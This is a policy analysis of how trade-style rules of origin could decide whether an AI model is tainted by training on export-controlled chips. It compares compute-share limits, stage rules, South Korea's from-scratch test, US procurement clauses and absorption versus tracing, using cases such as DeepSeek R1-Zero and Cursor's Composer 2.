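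The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission still uses them in enforcement, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

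The one-third guideline would be a poor test for removing taint. Suppose a company trains a base model with 3×10^25 operations, all on controlled chips, and another company adds 1.1×10^25 on unrestricted chips. The second company has exceeded one third and becomes a provider, but controlled chips still supplied 73% of the total training compute. The Commission also presumes that the modified model has systemic risk if the original did, so even the EU does not treat it as an entirely new model.

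Lawmakers who borrow these percentages should also check whether they are measured against the original compute or the combined total. A later training stage equal to a third of the original compute makes up a quarter of the combined total, and one equal to 25% of the original makes up 20%.

### Relative and absolute limits

A relative limit permits more controlled computing as the model gets larger. Under a 10% limit, a developer training a model with 10^27 operations could do 10^26 of them on controlled chips, which is twice the entire training compute of a model that took 5×10^25 operations. Yet the smaller model would be tainted if its developer used controlled chips for more than 5×10^24 operations.

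An absolute limit avoids that result but has its own weaknesses. If the limit is 10^25 operations, a developer could train ten models with 9×10^24 controlled operations each, and all ten would pass. A small developer could also do all its training on controlled chips and never reach the limit.

Absolute limits also go out of date, because a fixed amount of computing can become a smaller share of frontier training and still permit more capable models. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computing used for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, 10^25 operations would go from 10% of the largest run to 1% in about 20 months. Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between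 2012 and 2023. If that continued for two years, 10^25 operations would achieve what had previously taken 8×10^25.

Under a hypothetical combined rule, officials would ignore models with fewer than 10^23 controlled operations and treat all models with more than 10^25 as tainted. They would treat a model between those amounts as tainted if controlled operations made up more than 10% of its compute.

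| Hypothetical model | Total compute | Controlled compute | 10% limit alone | 10^25 limit alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University model | 5×10^22 | 5×10^22 (100%) | Tainted | Passes | Passes |
| Medium model | 2×10^24 | 1×10^24 (50%) | Tainted | Passes | Tainted |
| Large model, mostly unrestricted chips | 5×10^25 | 4×10^24 (8%) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Large model, all controlled chips | 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 (100%) | Tainted | Tainted | Tainted |
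| Frontier model | 1×10^27 | 1×10^26 (10%) | Passes | Tainted | Tainted |

The combined rule gives sensible results for the university and frontier models. It also limits how far a developer can dilute controlled computing, because once a model has more than 10^25 controlled operations, further training on unrestricted chips cannot make it pass.

The results in the middle of the table are less satisfactory, because the medium model is tainted while the large model passes with four times as much controlled computing. That makes sense if the government cares how much each model depended on controlled chips, but not if it wants to reduce the use of those chips. The developer could also make the medium model pass by increasing its unrestricted training from 10^24 to 9×10^24 operations.

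The combined rule also does not stop a developer from dividing controlled computing among many models. The November 2026 US rule addresses a similar problem by adding together the computing supplied through "linked data centers", which share resources and operate as a unit, as Morrison Foerster explains. A taint rule could likewise add up a developer's controlled training over a year. It would need to include training by subsidiaries and contractors, or the developer could divide the work among them.

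### When a small stage matters a lot

The share of training compute that ran on controlled chips is a poor measure of what those chips contributed if a little compute at the end of training can greatly improve a model. The clearest evidence of this comes from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's average score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reinforcement learning took about 101,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for V3. Chip-hours only approximate compute, but both runs used the same chip, the H800.

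If DeepSeek had trained V3 on unrestricted chips and used controlled ones only for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, the controlled share would have been about 3.5% of chip-hours. The model would pass both a 10% limit and a 5% limit, even though the reinforcement learning raised its score fivefold. However, that score covers only one type of problem, with answers a computer can easily check, so it does not show that 3.5% of the computing supplied most of the model's general knowledge or language ability.

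Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with many. This suggests that the base models could already solve the problems occasionally. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

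A taint rule does not have to settle this disagreement. Customers will usually pay more for a model that gets the right answer the first time than for one that gets it once in 200 attempts, so reinforcement learning can give the developer a large commercial gain even if the base model already had the ability. But the base model is also necessary, because the same reinforcement learning would achieve little on random weights. Dividing the credit between the two by percentage would be largely arbitrary.

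Fine-tuning can use even less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or roughly 10^19 operations, a few millionths of the compute used for the original pre-training. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 57%, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering. Most of the new skill came from the solutions, which a stronger Google model had written. A limit low enough to catch 10^19 operations would also cover many student projects, so the counting rules for distillation are a better way to handle such a case.

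Reinforcement learning sometimes takes a large share of training compute. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at "pretraining scale", on a cluster of 200,000 chips. At that scale, a 10% limit on controlled compute would catch a developer that did all its reinforcement learning on controlled chips. Evidence from 2025 cannot show what share reinforcement learning will take in later models, so lawmakers should not build an assumed share into the rule.

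A better response would be to apply the share limit to each major stage as well as to the whole model. In the R1-Zero example, the overall share would be 3.5%, but the share for reinforcement learning would be 100%, so the model would be tainted. The rule would still need to ignore very small amounts of computing. Otherwise, a few hours of fine-tuning on controlled chips could taint a model that had taken months to train on unrestricted chips.

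### How companies respond to stricter limits

*From Final Goods to Inputs* (Conconi, García-Santana and colleagues, 2018) examined whether origin rules changed what companies bought under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the USMCA replaced. To sell a product duty-free in the United States, a Mexican company often had to use North American inputs. The researchers recorded which inputs each of NAFTA's product rules restricted, then compared the growth of Mexico's imports from other NAFTA members and from the rest of the world between 1991 and 2003.

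Mexico's imports of the restricted inputs grew roughly 30 percentage points more slowly, on average, from outside NAFTA than from inside it. The effect was stronger where companies had more to gain by complying. Comparing many inputs and countries makes it less likely that a general change in the Mexican economy explains the result. The study is good evidence that a rule on finished goods can shift demand for their inputs.

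A stricter content rule can reduce demand for the inputs it favors. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2024), in *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, model companies that can either meet a regional content requirement or ignore it and pay the tariff. As the requirement rises, companies that still comply use more regional parts, but others find this no longer worthwhile and go back to the cheapest suppliers. Beyond some point, total use of regional parts falls. The paper applies the model to North American cars, for which the USMCA raised the requirement from 62.5% to 75%. The ordinary US tariff on cars was only 2.5% when the countries negotiated that change, so a carmaker had a limited amount to lose by ignoring the requirement.

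The same could happen with AI. Suppose four developers use equal amounts of training compute, each with 40% of it on controlled chips. Selling to the coalition is worth $65 million to each developer. Replacing one percentage point of controlled compute costs the first developer $1 million, the second $2 million, the third $4 million and the fourth $8 million. A developer complies only if complying costs less than the market is worth.

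| Hypothetical limit on compute share | Developers that comply | Average compute share |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 40% |
| 30% | 3 | 32.5% |
| 20% | 2 | 30% |
| 10% | 2 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 | 30% |

A zero limit leads to more controlled compute than a 10% limit, because the second developer gives up on the coalition's market and returns to using 40% controlled compute. The best limit depends on how much access to that market is worth. If access were worth $170 million, three developers would comply even with a zero limit, and the average share of controlled compute would fall to 10%.

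AI differs from carmaking in several ways that affect how far the economic studies apply. A carmaker that misses the USMCA requirement can pay the tariff and still sell the car. A developer with a tainted model could not sell it in the coalition at all, so developers have more reason to comply. To comply, a carmaker must put compliant parts in every car, whereas a developer can train one compliant model and sell it to every customer in the coalition. Large developers can spread the cost of training that model over more sales, so a strict limit would favour them over small ones.

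The most important difference is that the NAFTA study measured where Mexico bought its inputs, not how many the world produced, so its results can't be used to predict total chip use. If one developer gives up its controlled chips to comply, a competitor with no interest in the coalition's market may buy them. The first developer's models would become untainted, but the total amount of controlled computing would stay the same. Others are likely to buy controlled chips as long as the chips are scarce, so an import rule would reduce their total use only if it covered enough of the world market.

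### Choosing a limit

If a government wants to reduce demand for controlled chips, it should count operations across all of a developer's models. Ten models that each ran 5% of their operations on controlled chips can together use more controlled computing than one model that ran 50%. The government should set the limit low but not necessarily at zero, because the rule won't reduce demand if too many developers decide to sell elsewhere. It could start with a higher limit and lower it as more countries join and unrestricted chips become easier to buy.

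If the aim is to deny developers the gain from controlled chips, the limit should apply to each model, since developers gain by selling the model. The R1-Zero result suggests that an overall limit of 10% would be too generous for this purpose. Separate limits for pre-training and reinforcement learning, plus an absolute ceiling for very large models, would work better. A zero limit would deny even the smallest gain, but it would treat a developer that accidentally rented a few controlled chips the same as one that had smuggled thousands.

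An allowance meant only to make the rule easier to administer can be much smaller. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 equally fast chips in a rented cluster turn out to be controlled. They did 0.5% of the training, so a 1% allowance would cover the mistake. Measurement error does not require a much larger allowance. If a developer's estimates of controlled and unrestricted computing could each be 30% too high or too low, a true share of 1% would appear as something between 0.5% and 1.8%. A true share of 10% could appear as anything from 6% to 17%, so a 10% limit would produce more measurement disputes than a 1% limit would produce among developers that had used almost no controlled computing.

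These aims can conflict. A 1% limit is easy to justify as an allowance for mistakes, and it keeps developers from getting most of the gain from controlled chips, but it may drive away developers that would have complied with a 10% limit. A coalition that controls most of the market for AI can probably sustain the stricter limit. A small coalition would do better to start with a higher limit, even though part of the ability of some models it admits will come from controlled chips.

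## Rules that pick one training stage to fix a model's origin

A compute share depends on many decisions about what to count, and officials can check few of them without the developer's records. Lawmakers could avoid most of the counting with a stage rule, which assigns a product's origin to the place where one named production step happened. Customs authorities have used stage rules for computer chips since 1989. In January 2026 South Korea disqualified an AI model under a similar test, and in March the United States proposed a much vaguer one for the AI its agencies buy.

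### Where a chip comes from

Making a chip takes several steps, often in different countries. Engineers design the circuits. A fabrication plant, or fab, forms them on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Another plant cuts up the wafer, seals each chip in a package and tests it. An importer who has to declare one country of origin could make a case for the country where any of these three steps took place.

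*Commission Regulation (EEC) No 288/89* (1989) based the origin of integrated circuits on where diffusion took place. Diffusion is the step in the fab that forms the circuits by adding another substance to selected parts of the silicon. European law already gave goods the origin of their last substantial processing, in nearly the same words as today, so the regulation only had to specify which step that was. The European Commission reasoned that diffusion was highly sophisticated, needed great precision and depended on a large investment in research. It considered assembly and testing so much less important that even together they could not count as substantial. It said that diffusion completed "the intelligent contribution" to the circuit and gave it "all its functional capabilities".

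This favoured companies with fabs in Europe over those that only assembled chips there. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, NEC was the only Japanese company making chips from the wafer up in Europe, at a plant in Scotland. Fujitsu assembled chips in Ireland, and Toshiba and Hitachi did so in West Germany, so chips from those plants did not count as European under the rule. Among the big American companies, Motorola had a fab in Scotland, and Intel and Harris did some fabrication in France through joint ventures. Tech Monitor expected the Japanese companies to conclude that they would have to build European fabs.

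China used the same step for a different purpose. On 11 April 2025, the day Beijing raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the location of the wafer fab as a chip's origin, whether or not the chip was packaged. The association based this on customs rules under which origin depends on a change in the four-digit tariff code, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025). Packaging a chip doesn't change that code.

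Baptista and Pan (2025) report in *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs* that chips from AMD and Qualcomm escaped the tariffs. The companies design these chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so the chips counted as Taiwanese. Intel, Texas Instruments and other companies with American fabs faced the full rate. AMD's shares rose 6% that day, while Intel's fell more than 6% and Texas Instruments' more than 8%. Other tariff news also affected share prices, but they moved in the direction one would expect from the notice. Chinese foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, also stood to gain, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

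Analysts at Bernstein called the notice a big surprise because investors had generally assumed that packaging determined a chip's origin. They added that a fab is much harder to move than a packaging plant. The EU seems to have moved in the opposite direction. The Trade Hub's *Electronic integrated circuits* gives the EU's current general rule as a change of tariff heading or the assembly of the semiconductor, though it still lists diffusion among the other rules for chips. A chip fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia could therefore count as Malaysian in the EU and Taiwanese in China.

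### Pre-training as the equivalent step

The Commission's reasons for choosing diffusion would support treating pre-training as the decisive step for an AI model. Pre-training requires sophisticated engineering and extensive research, and usually gives the model most of its general knowledge. A rule based on it would be easy to state: a model originates where its developer carried out the first large training run.

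Packaging protects a chip's circuits and connects them to other equipment, but adds no new ones. The comparison fails on this important point because post-training can change what a model can do, as reinforcement learning did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It would therefore be inaccurate to say that pre-training gives a model all its functional capabilities.

A training run is also much easier to move than a fab. A chipmaker that wanted European origin in 1989 had to build a plant, hire engineers and stay for years, but under a pre-training rule a developer could rent a French data centre for three months to get French origin for a model, and then leave. The rule would still affect where developers rent computing, but it would not tie them to a country as the diffusion rule was likely to tie chipmakers.

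To apply the rule to taint, lawmakers would consider which chips were used for pre-training instead of where it took place, and a model would be tainted if those chips were controlled. Officials would then have to investigate only one training run. But a developer could pre-train a model on unrestricted chips and do all its reinforcement learning on controlled ones, and the model would not count as tainted.

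### Solar cells and the anti-circumvention test

A company can respond to a stage rule by moving only the named stage, as solar cell manufacturers did. In 2012 the US Commerce Department imposed duties on cells from China to offset unfairly low prices and subsidies. Under the duty orders, a cell originates where its maker adds the "p/n junction", the boundary between two differently treated layers of silicon that lets the cell generate a current. Manufacturers began adding the junction to Chinese wafers in Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, so the finished cells no longer counted as Chinese.

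In 2022 an American producer, Auxin Solar, asked the department to investigate. The department's final determination, in the Federal Register (2023), extended the duties to cells completed in the four countries from Chinese wafers. The duties applied to a module, which is a panel of joined cells, only if its wafers were Chinese and more than two of these six components were too: silver paste, aluminium frames, glass, backsheets, ethylene vinyl acetate sheets, and junction boxes. Otherwise, the duties applied to neither the module nor the cells inside it.

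| Hypothetical module made in Vietnam | Wafers | Chinese components, out of six | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chinese | Glass, frames and silver paste | Covered |
| Second | Chinese | Glass and frames | Not covered |
| Third | Made in Vietnam from Chinese polysilicon | All six | Not covered |

The second result shows the weakness of counting components, since the manufacturer could escape by replacing whichever one was cheapest to replace. The third follows because the department went back only as far as the wafer, and did not treat a wafer as Chinese merely because its raw material, polysilicon, came from China.

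The determination applied to whole countries, with exceptions for certain exporters in Malaysia and Vietnam that used wafers from particular suppliers. Companies that ignored the department's questionnaires or refused inspection lost most of their chances to certify that their products were outside the duties. President Biden had already suspended collection of these duties on most such imports until June 2024, which delayed the finding's full effect.

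The US Court of International Trade's *BYD (H.K.) Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2025) sets out the legal test. The department first decides whether the product underwent substantial transformation in the third country. If it did not, it still originates in China and the duties apply. If it did, the department can extend the duties only if all of these conditions hold:

- The product is of the same class or kind as the goods already subject to duties.
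- A company completed or assembled it in the third country from parts made in the original country.
- That process was "minor or insignificant".
- The parts from the original country make up a significant portion of the product's total value.
- Action is appropriate to prevent evasion.

Most disputes concern the third condition, for which the statute lists five factors: the level of investment in the third country, the research and development done there, the nature of the production process, the extent of the production facilities, and whether the processing adds only a small proportion of the product's value. No factor is decisive as a matter of law, and none has a fixed percentage. The department considers further matters, such as whether the processing company is affiliated with the parts supplier, only after finding that all the conditions hold.

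BYD, a Chinese manufacturer, had contractors in Cambodia turn its wafers into cells and modules. The department accepted that this work involved more stages than making the wafers and that each stage needed advanced technology. The work also accounted for more than a third of the product's value, but the department called that proportion small, citing similar figures in earlier cases. It found the whole process minor, mainly because nobody did any research in Cambodia, while research in China had been of "preeminent importance" to the industry.

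The court upheld the finding in May 2025. It agreed with BYD that the department should have considered the contractors' factories, because the law concerns what happens in a country, not which company does it. But the mistake did not change the outcome, since the research factor had decided the case. In a companion case from Thailand, one manufacturer lost on research alone, although the other four factors favoured it. The US Court of International Trade upheld that finding on the same day in *Canadian Solar International Limited v. United States* (2025).

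These rulings show more about the department's discretion than about what "minor" means. The judge in BYD's case acknowledged that the record might have supported the opposite conclusion, but he only had to decide whether the evidence allowed the department's conclusion. The Vietnamese case is still open. The court approved a revised finding in March 2026, and a Vietnamese company in the Trina Solar group appealed, according to MLex's *Vietnamese company appeals US trade court ruling on solar cells* (2026). The US Department of Commerce's *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Cells, Whether or Not Assembled Into Modules* (2025) placed antidumping duties directly on cells from all four countries.

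For AI, a base model corresponds roughly to the wafer, and post-training to the work done in Cambodia. A developer in country B that downloaded a model from country A and followed a published recipe for reinforcement learning would be in much the same position as BYD, even if the run was long and expensive. A developer that invented its own training methods would have a better case. This distinction is attractive because it credits skill as well as computing. However, research teams often work in several countries and publish their results openly, so it may be harder to determine where a method was invented than where the chips were located.

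The research factor also has no connection with controlled chips. The structure of the finding on modules is a more useful precedent for a taint rule. A hypothetical version would treat a model as tainted if its developer used controlled chips to train the base model and for at least two of three later activities: generating synthetic data, reinforcement learning, and producing a teacher's outputs. Officials would not have to measure the share of work done on controlled chips. But the rule would treat an hour of generating synthetic data on those chips the same as a month, and a developer could avoid the rule by moving one small activity to other chips.

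### South Korea's from-scratch test

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to develop a national AI model, using state-funded computing, to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. According to Digital Today, the ministry's guidance called for a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pre-training, and excluded models made by fine-tuning a foreign one.

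The ministry scored the five teams in the first round out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user ratings. It announced the results on 15 January 2026. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI. But the ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, for failing to meet the independence requirement.

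Naver's model could process images and video as well as text. It did this with an encoder, a component that turns images into numbers a language model can work with. Naver had taken the encoder's weights from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The licence allowed this, and Naver had disclosed it in its technical report.

The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes a three-part ministry assessment. The technical part required the team to train the model from randomly initialised weights, using its own architecture and data. The policy part required control of the model without outside licensing restrictions, and the ethical part required openness and compliance with open-source licences. Naver failed the technical part. The ministry's deputy head, Ryu Je-myung, said a team could start from an existing open model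 only if it made efforts to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with data it had secured itself.

At the same briefing, the ministry gave a slightly different explanation. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials said that using outside encoders was common and that the problem was Naver's use of the Qwen weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. A team that downloaded Qwen's encoder and trained it for another month would fail a test that required resetting the weights, but might pass one that only required updating them. The ministry promised clearer standards for the next round, with scores that depended on how much of the training a team had done itself.

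Naver later argued that it had an encoder of its own and that the borrowed one made up a small part of the model. The ministry said this explanation came too late to consider. It therefore never decided whether a model could contain a small amount of foreign weights. Most trade agreements include a de minimis allowance for small amounts of foreign material.

Critics disagreed with the standard itself. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that legal rights matter more than where the weights came from. If a Korean company can modify and operate a model without anyone's permission, he argued, it has the independence the country needs. Others said some foreign components were reasonable given that the project aimed for 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the decision, saying that the government intends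 to use the models in critical infrastructure and should avoid any risk of technological dependence. He also thought the ministry should define independence as concretely as possible.

Kyung-jeon Lee's argument is strong for weights that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence, since Alibaba cannot take them back. It is weaker for future models, because a team that relies on Qwen's encoder may have to wait for Alibaba to publish a better one and doesn't gain the experience of training its own.

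Naver and NC AI declined to try again, and a startup, Motif Technologies, took the vacant place. In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three teams, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. This time it cited the combined results of benchmarks, expert review and user ratings. The margins were narrow, with gaps between first and last place of 4 points out of 40 for benchmarks, 2.4 out of 35 for expert review and 5 out of 25 for user ratings, according to 안 (2026) in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*.

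Motif objected to its elimination. Its model had scored 47 on an outside index of AI performance, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry defended its weighting and said it would decide on the objection within 15 days. It plans to choose the final two teams at the end of 2026.

The Korean test is simple enough to work when the developer is honest about its training. The ministry's panel of ten outside experts read technical reports and training logs, and in Naver's case the decisive fact was in the company's own report. However, the test would be of little use as a taint rule, because it doesn't consider which chips a model was trained on. The government is giving the surviving teams more of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are foreign, and this doesn't affect whether their models count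 as Korean. A model trained from random weights on smuggled chips would also meet the technical criterion.

### "Developed and produced in the United States"

The US government tried to define a model's origin without naming a training stage. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other federal agencies, published a draft contract clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as AI systems "developed and produced in the ...". It would also have banned AI components that non-US entities manufactured, developed or controlled.

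The draft included no test for either phrase. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) gave the example of a US company's model that was trained on data labelled in Kenya, includes open-source components from laboratories around the world, and runs in Virginia on chips designed in California and made in Taiwan. The draft did not specify which of these facts mattered. The firm thought contractors who guessed wrong and made a false certification might face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

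The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* raised further cases on behalf of contractors, such as a company with half its staff abroad, or one with its headquarters in the United States and its language model elsewhere. The coalition said there is little or no way to verify where open-source models were developed. It proposed looking at who controls the model and where the weights are hosted and operated, possibly drawing on existing country-of-origin tests.

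A model could also meet one of the draft's two requirements but not the other. If the American subsidiary of a British company designed and trained a model entirely in Texas, the model would be "developed and produced in the United States", but agencies could not use it because a non-US entity would control it.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026 that appears to drop the American-only requirement, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Instead, the draft bars foreign governments from controlling the model or being able to compel disclosure of US government data, and bars adversary governments from developing, managing or operating the model. GSA took comments until 3 August and asked whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign ownership or control.

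Control is a better test for GSA's purpose, since an agency worried about its data needs to know who can access it now. It also avoids tracing every contributor. But it doesn't show officials which chips trained the model, and its result can change when a company sells its controlling stake, even if the weights stay the same. A coalition that wanted to keep out tainted models therefore could not use GSA's test.

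### Composer 2, an American model on a Chinese base

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Reports then said it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot confirmed this and said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

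Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company adapted Kimi K2.5, which it chose after testing possible base models on coding knowledge and other criteria. Cursor continued the pre-training on a large body of data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Cursor says about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model went into the base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5. Cursor did more of its own training this time, and the base's share of the compute fell to about 15%.

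Public information about the chips is incomplete. Cursor did the continued pre-training on Nvidia B300s, from the Blackwell generation. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor also wrote special software for training on Blackwell chips and spread the reinforcement learning over several regions, but names no countries. Moonshot has said that it trained Kimi K2, which it later developed into K2.5, on Nvidia H800s, so at least part of K2.5's training likely used H800s. Whether those chips would count as controlled depends on the date a rule uses, as with DeepSeek's H800s.

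The table is therefore based on the hypothetical assumption that all the base's compute ran on controlled chips and that Cursor did all its own training in the United States on chips that count as unrestricted. Another assumption is that Moonshot trained the base in China.

| Rule | Composer 2 (25% from the base) | Composer 2.5 (15% from the base) |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch rule | Fails as an American model | Fails as an American model |
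| Pre-training rule, using the first large run | Chinese | Chinese |
| Substantial transformation | Uncertain, with a reasonable case for American | Uncertain, with a slightly better case for American |
| EU one-third rule | Cursor becomes the provider | Cursor becomes the provider |
| Compute share limit of 10% | Tainted | Tainted |
| Compute share limit of 20% | Tainted | Passes |
| Direct product rule with no minimum size | Covered | Covered |
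| Direct product rule of January 2025 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The from-scratch and pre-training rules give the same answer for both models, and would do so no matter how much training Cursor added. This makes the rules predictable, but it also means a model can count as Chinese even when an American company did 85% of the computing.

Under the substantial transformation test, Cursor could argue that it turned a general model into a specialised programming agent. It could also cite its finding that reinforcement learning improved the model's results over repeated attempts as well as on average, which suggests new abilities and not just more reliable use of old ones. An opponent would reply that Kimi K2.5 could already write software and that Cursor picked it partly for that reason. The larger amount of later training strengthens the argument for Composer 2.5 only a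 little.

The EU's one-third rule is easy to apply here. Cursor's training was about three times the size of the original training for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5, both far above the threshold. Cursor is therefore a provider, but the rule doesn't determine whether either model is European, American or Chinese.

Under a compute share limit, Cursor can reduce the base model's share by training more. To get it down to 10%, Cursor would need to use nine times as much compute as Moonshot. Both of Cursor's own figures for that share would change if officials counted generated text or synthetic data differently. If the rule treated the B300s as controlled and Moonshot's chips as unrestricted, the controlled shares would be 75% and 85%.

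Both models probably fall below the January 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach it with the base supplying a quarter of the total, Moonshot would have had to use 2.5×10^25 operations. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so by the standard formula that would have required about 130 trillion training tokens, almost nine times as many as DeepSeek-V3. For Composer 2.5 to reach the threshold, the base would have needed 78 trillion tokens, which is still unlikely. A direct product rule with no minimum size would cover both models because of the chips used to train the base, and Cursor's later training would not change that.

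Composer 2 also shows that the word "pre-training" is ambiguous. Cursor calls its first stage "continued pretraining", so a rule that gave a model the origin of its pre-training, without specifying which run, could lead to either country. If the law used the last such run, Composer 2 would be American. If it used the first, a developer could exploit the rule by training a small base with 10^23 operations on unrestricted chips, then continuing with 10^25 operations on controlled ones. The model's origin would depend only on the first run, even though 99% of the operations were performed on controlled chips.

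A minimum size for the first run would help, as long as lawmakers set it in proportion to the finished model. For example, they could define the named stage as the earliest run or series of runs that makes up at least half the total compute. For Composer 2, that would include much of Cursor's own training, so the stage would cover work by two companies, probably in two countries and on two kinds of chip. Officials would also have to measure compute, which the stage rule was meant to avoid.

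## Training in several stages and several countries

Two companies trained Composer 2, and many more can train a model with public weights, one after another. If a rule limits the share of compute done on controlled chips, officials must decide how much of an earlier model's share carries over to a later model built from it. They must also decide how to treat a single training run that uses chips in several countries. Trade agreements have methods for similar problems that arise when parts move between factories, and the United States, Mexico and Canada have been arguing over one of those methods since 2021.

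### Absorption and tracing

When a carmaker installs an engine in a car, both the engine and the car may have to meet a minimum regional content. Under absorption, also called roll-up, officials test the engine first. If it passes, they count its whole value as regional when they test the car, including any foreign pistons. If it fails, they count its whole value as foreign. Under tracing, they count the exact value of the foreign pistons as foreign when they test the car, whether or not the engine passed.

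Absorption saves paperwork, because the carmaker needs a certificate for the engine but not a list of everything inside it. But small differences in the engine can cause large differences in the result for the car. Some agreements use absorption only when it helps the producer. The CPTPP, a trade agreement mostly among Pacific countries, for example, lets a producer count the regional content of a part that failed its own test.

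### The North American car dispute

Under the USMCA, a passenger car must meet a 75% content requirement and have "core parts" that originate in North America. These are the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axle, suspension, steering and, in some cars, an advanced battery. A carmaker may treat them as a single part when testing whether they originate there.

The governments disagreed about whether foreign materials in core parts that pass their own test still count as foreign when the whole car is tested. In a hypothetical car with a net cost of $30,000, the core parts cost $12,000 and contain $3,000 of foreign materials, so they are 75% regional and pass. The rest of the car costs $18,000 and contains $6,000 of foreign materials. With absorption, only the $6,000 counts as foreign, so the car is 80% regional and qualifies. With tracing, $9,000 counts as foreign, so the car is 70% regional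 and does not qualify.

Mexico and Canada argued for absorption, which they said all three governments had agreed to during the negotiations to help carmakers meet the higher requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026). The United States argued that the tests for core parts and for the whole car were separate, and that the special calculation rules applied only to the core parts test. A dispute panel ruled for Mexico and Canada in December 2022, and the agreement has no appeal procedure. The governments published the panel's report on 11 January 2023.

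The United States still has not accepted the result, and USTR's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved in July 2026. The report estimates that absorption could mean 10 to 20 percent less North American content per vehicle. USTR was defending its own side of the case, and some of the carmakers' data behind the estimate are confidential. The direction of the effect is clear, though, because absorption lets a carmaker ignore foreign materials that tracing would count. Foreign carmakers with US plants urged the United States to adopt the panel's reading. Also in July 2026, the United States declined to renew the agreement, which stays in force while the three countries negotiate, according to Law360's *US Not Renewing USMCA, But Deal Still In Force For Now*.

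A treaty on AI models could cause the same dispute if it set a limit on controlled compute without specifying how to count inherited content.

### Two hypothetical chains

In both chains below, a model is tainted if more than 25% of its training compute ran on controlled chips. One company trains a base model, and another trains it further. The figures are hypothetical, and a unit can be any fixed number of operations.

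| Hypothetical chain | Base model | Second stage | Absorption | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 units, 2.4 controlled (24%, passes) | 10 units, 4 controlled | 4 ÷ 20 = 20%, passes | 6.4 ÷ 20 = 32%, tainted |
| Second | 10 units, 3 controlled (30%, tainted) | 20 units, none controlled | 10 ÷ 30 = 33%, tainted | 3 ÷ 30 = 10%, passes |

Absorption admits a model with 32% controlled compute and excludes one with 10%. This outcome is hard to defend if the coalition wants to judge how much each model depended on controlled chips.

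Absorption makes more sense if the coalition wants to discourage companies from building on tainted models. In the second chain, absorption counts all 10 units of the base as controlled, so the second company would need to add 30 clean units to bring the controlled share down to 25%. Under tracing it would need to add only two, so it would have little reason to avoid the tainted base.

A strict coalition could calculate both figures and use the higher, which would taint both models, while using the lower would admit both. The CPTPP approach is close to using the lower figure, because it counts the foreign content of parts that pass as regional and still counts the regional content of parts that fail.

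### Second incorporation

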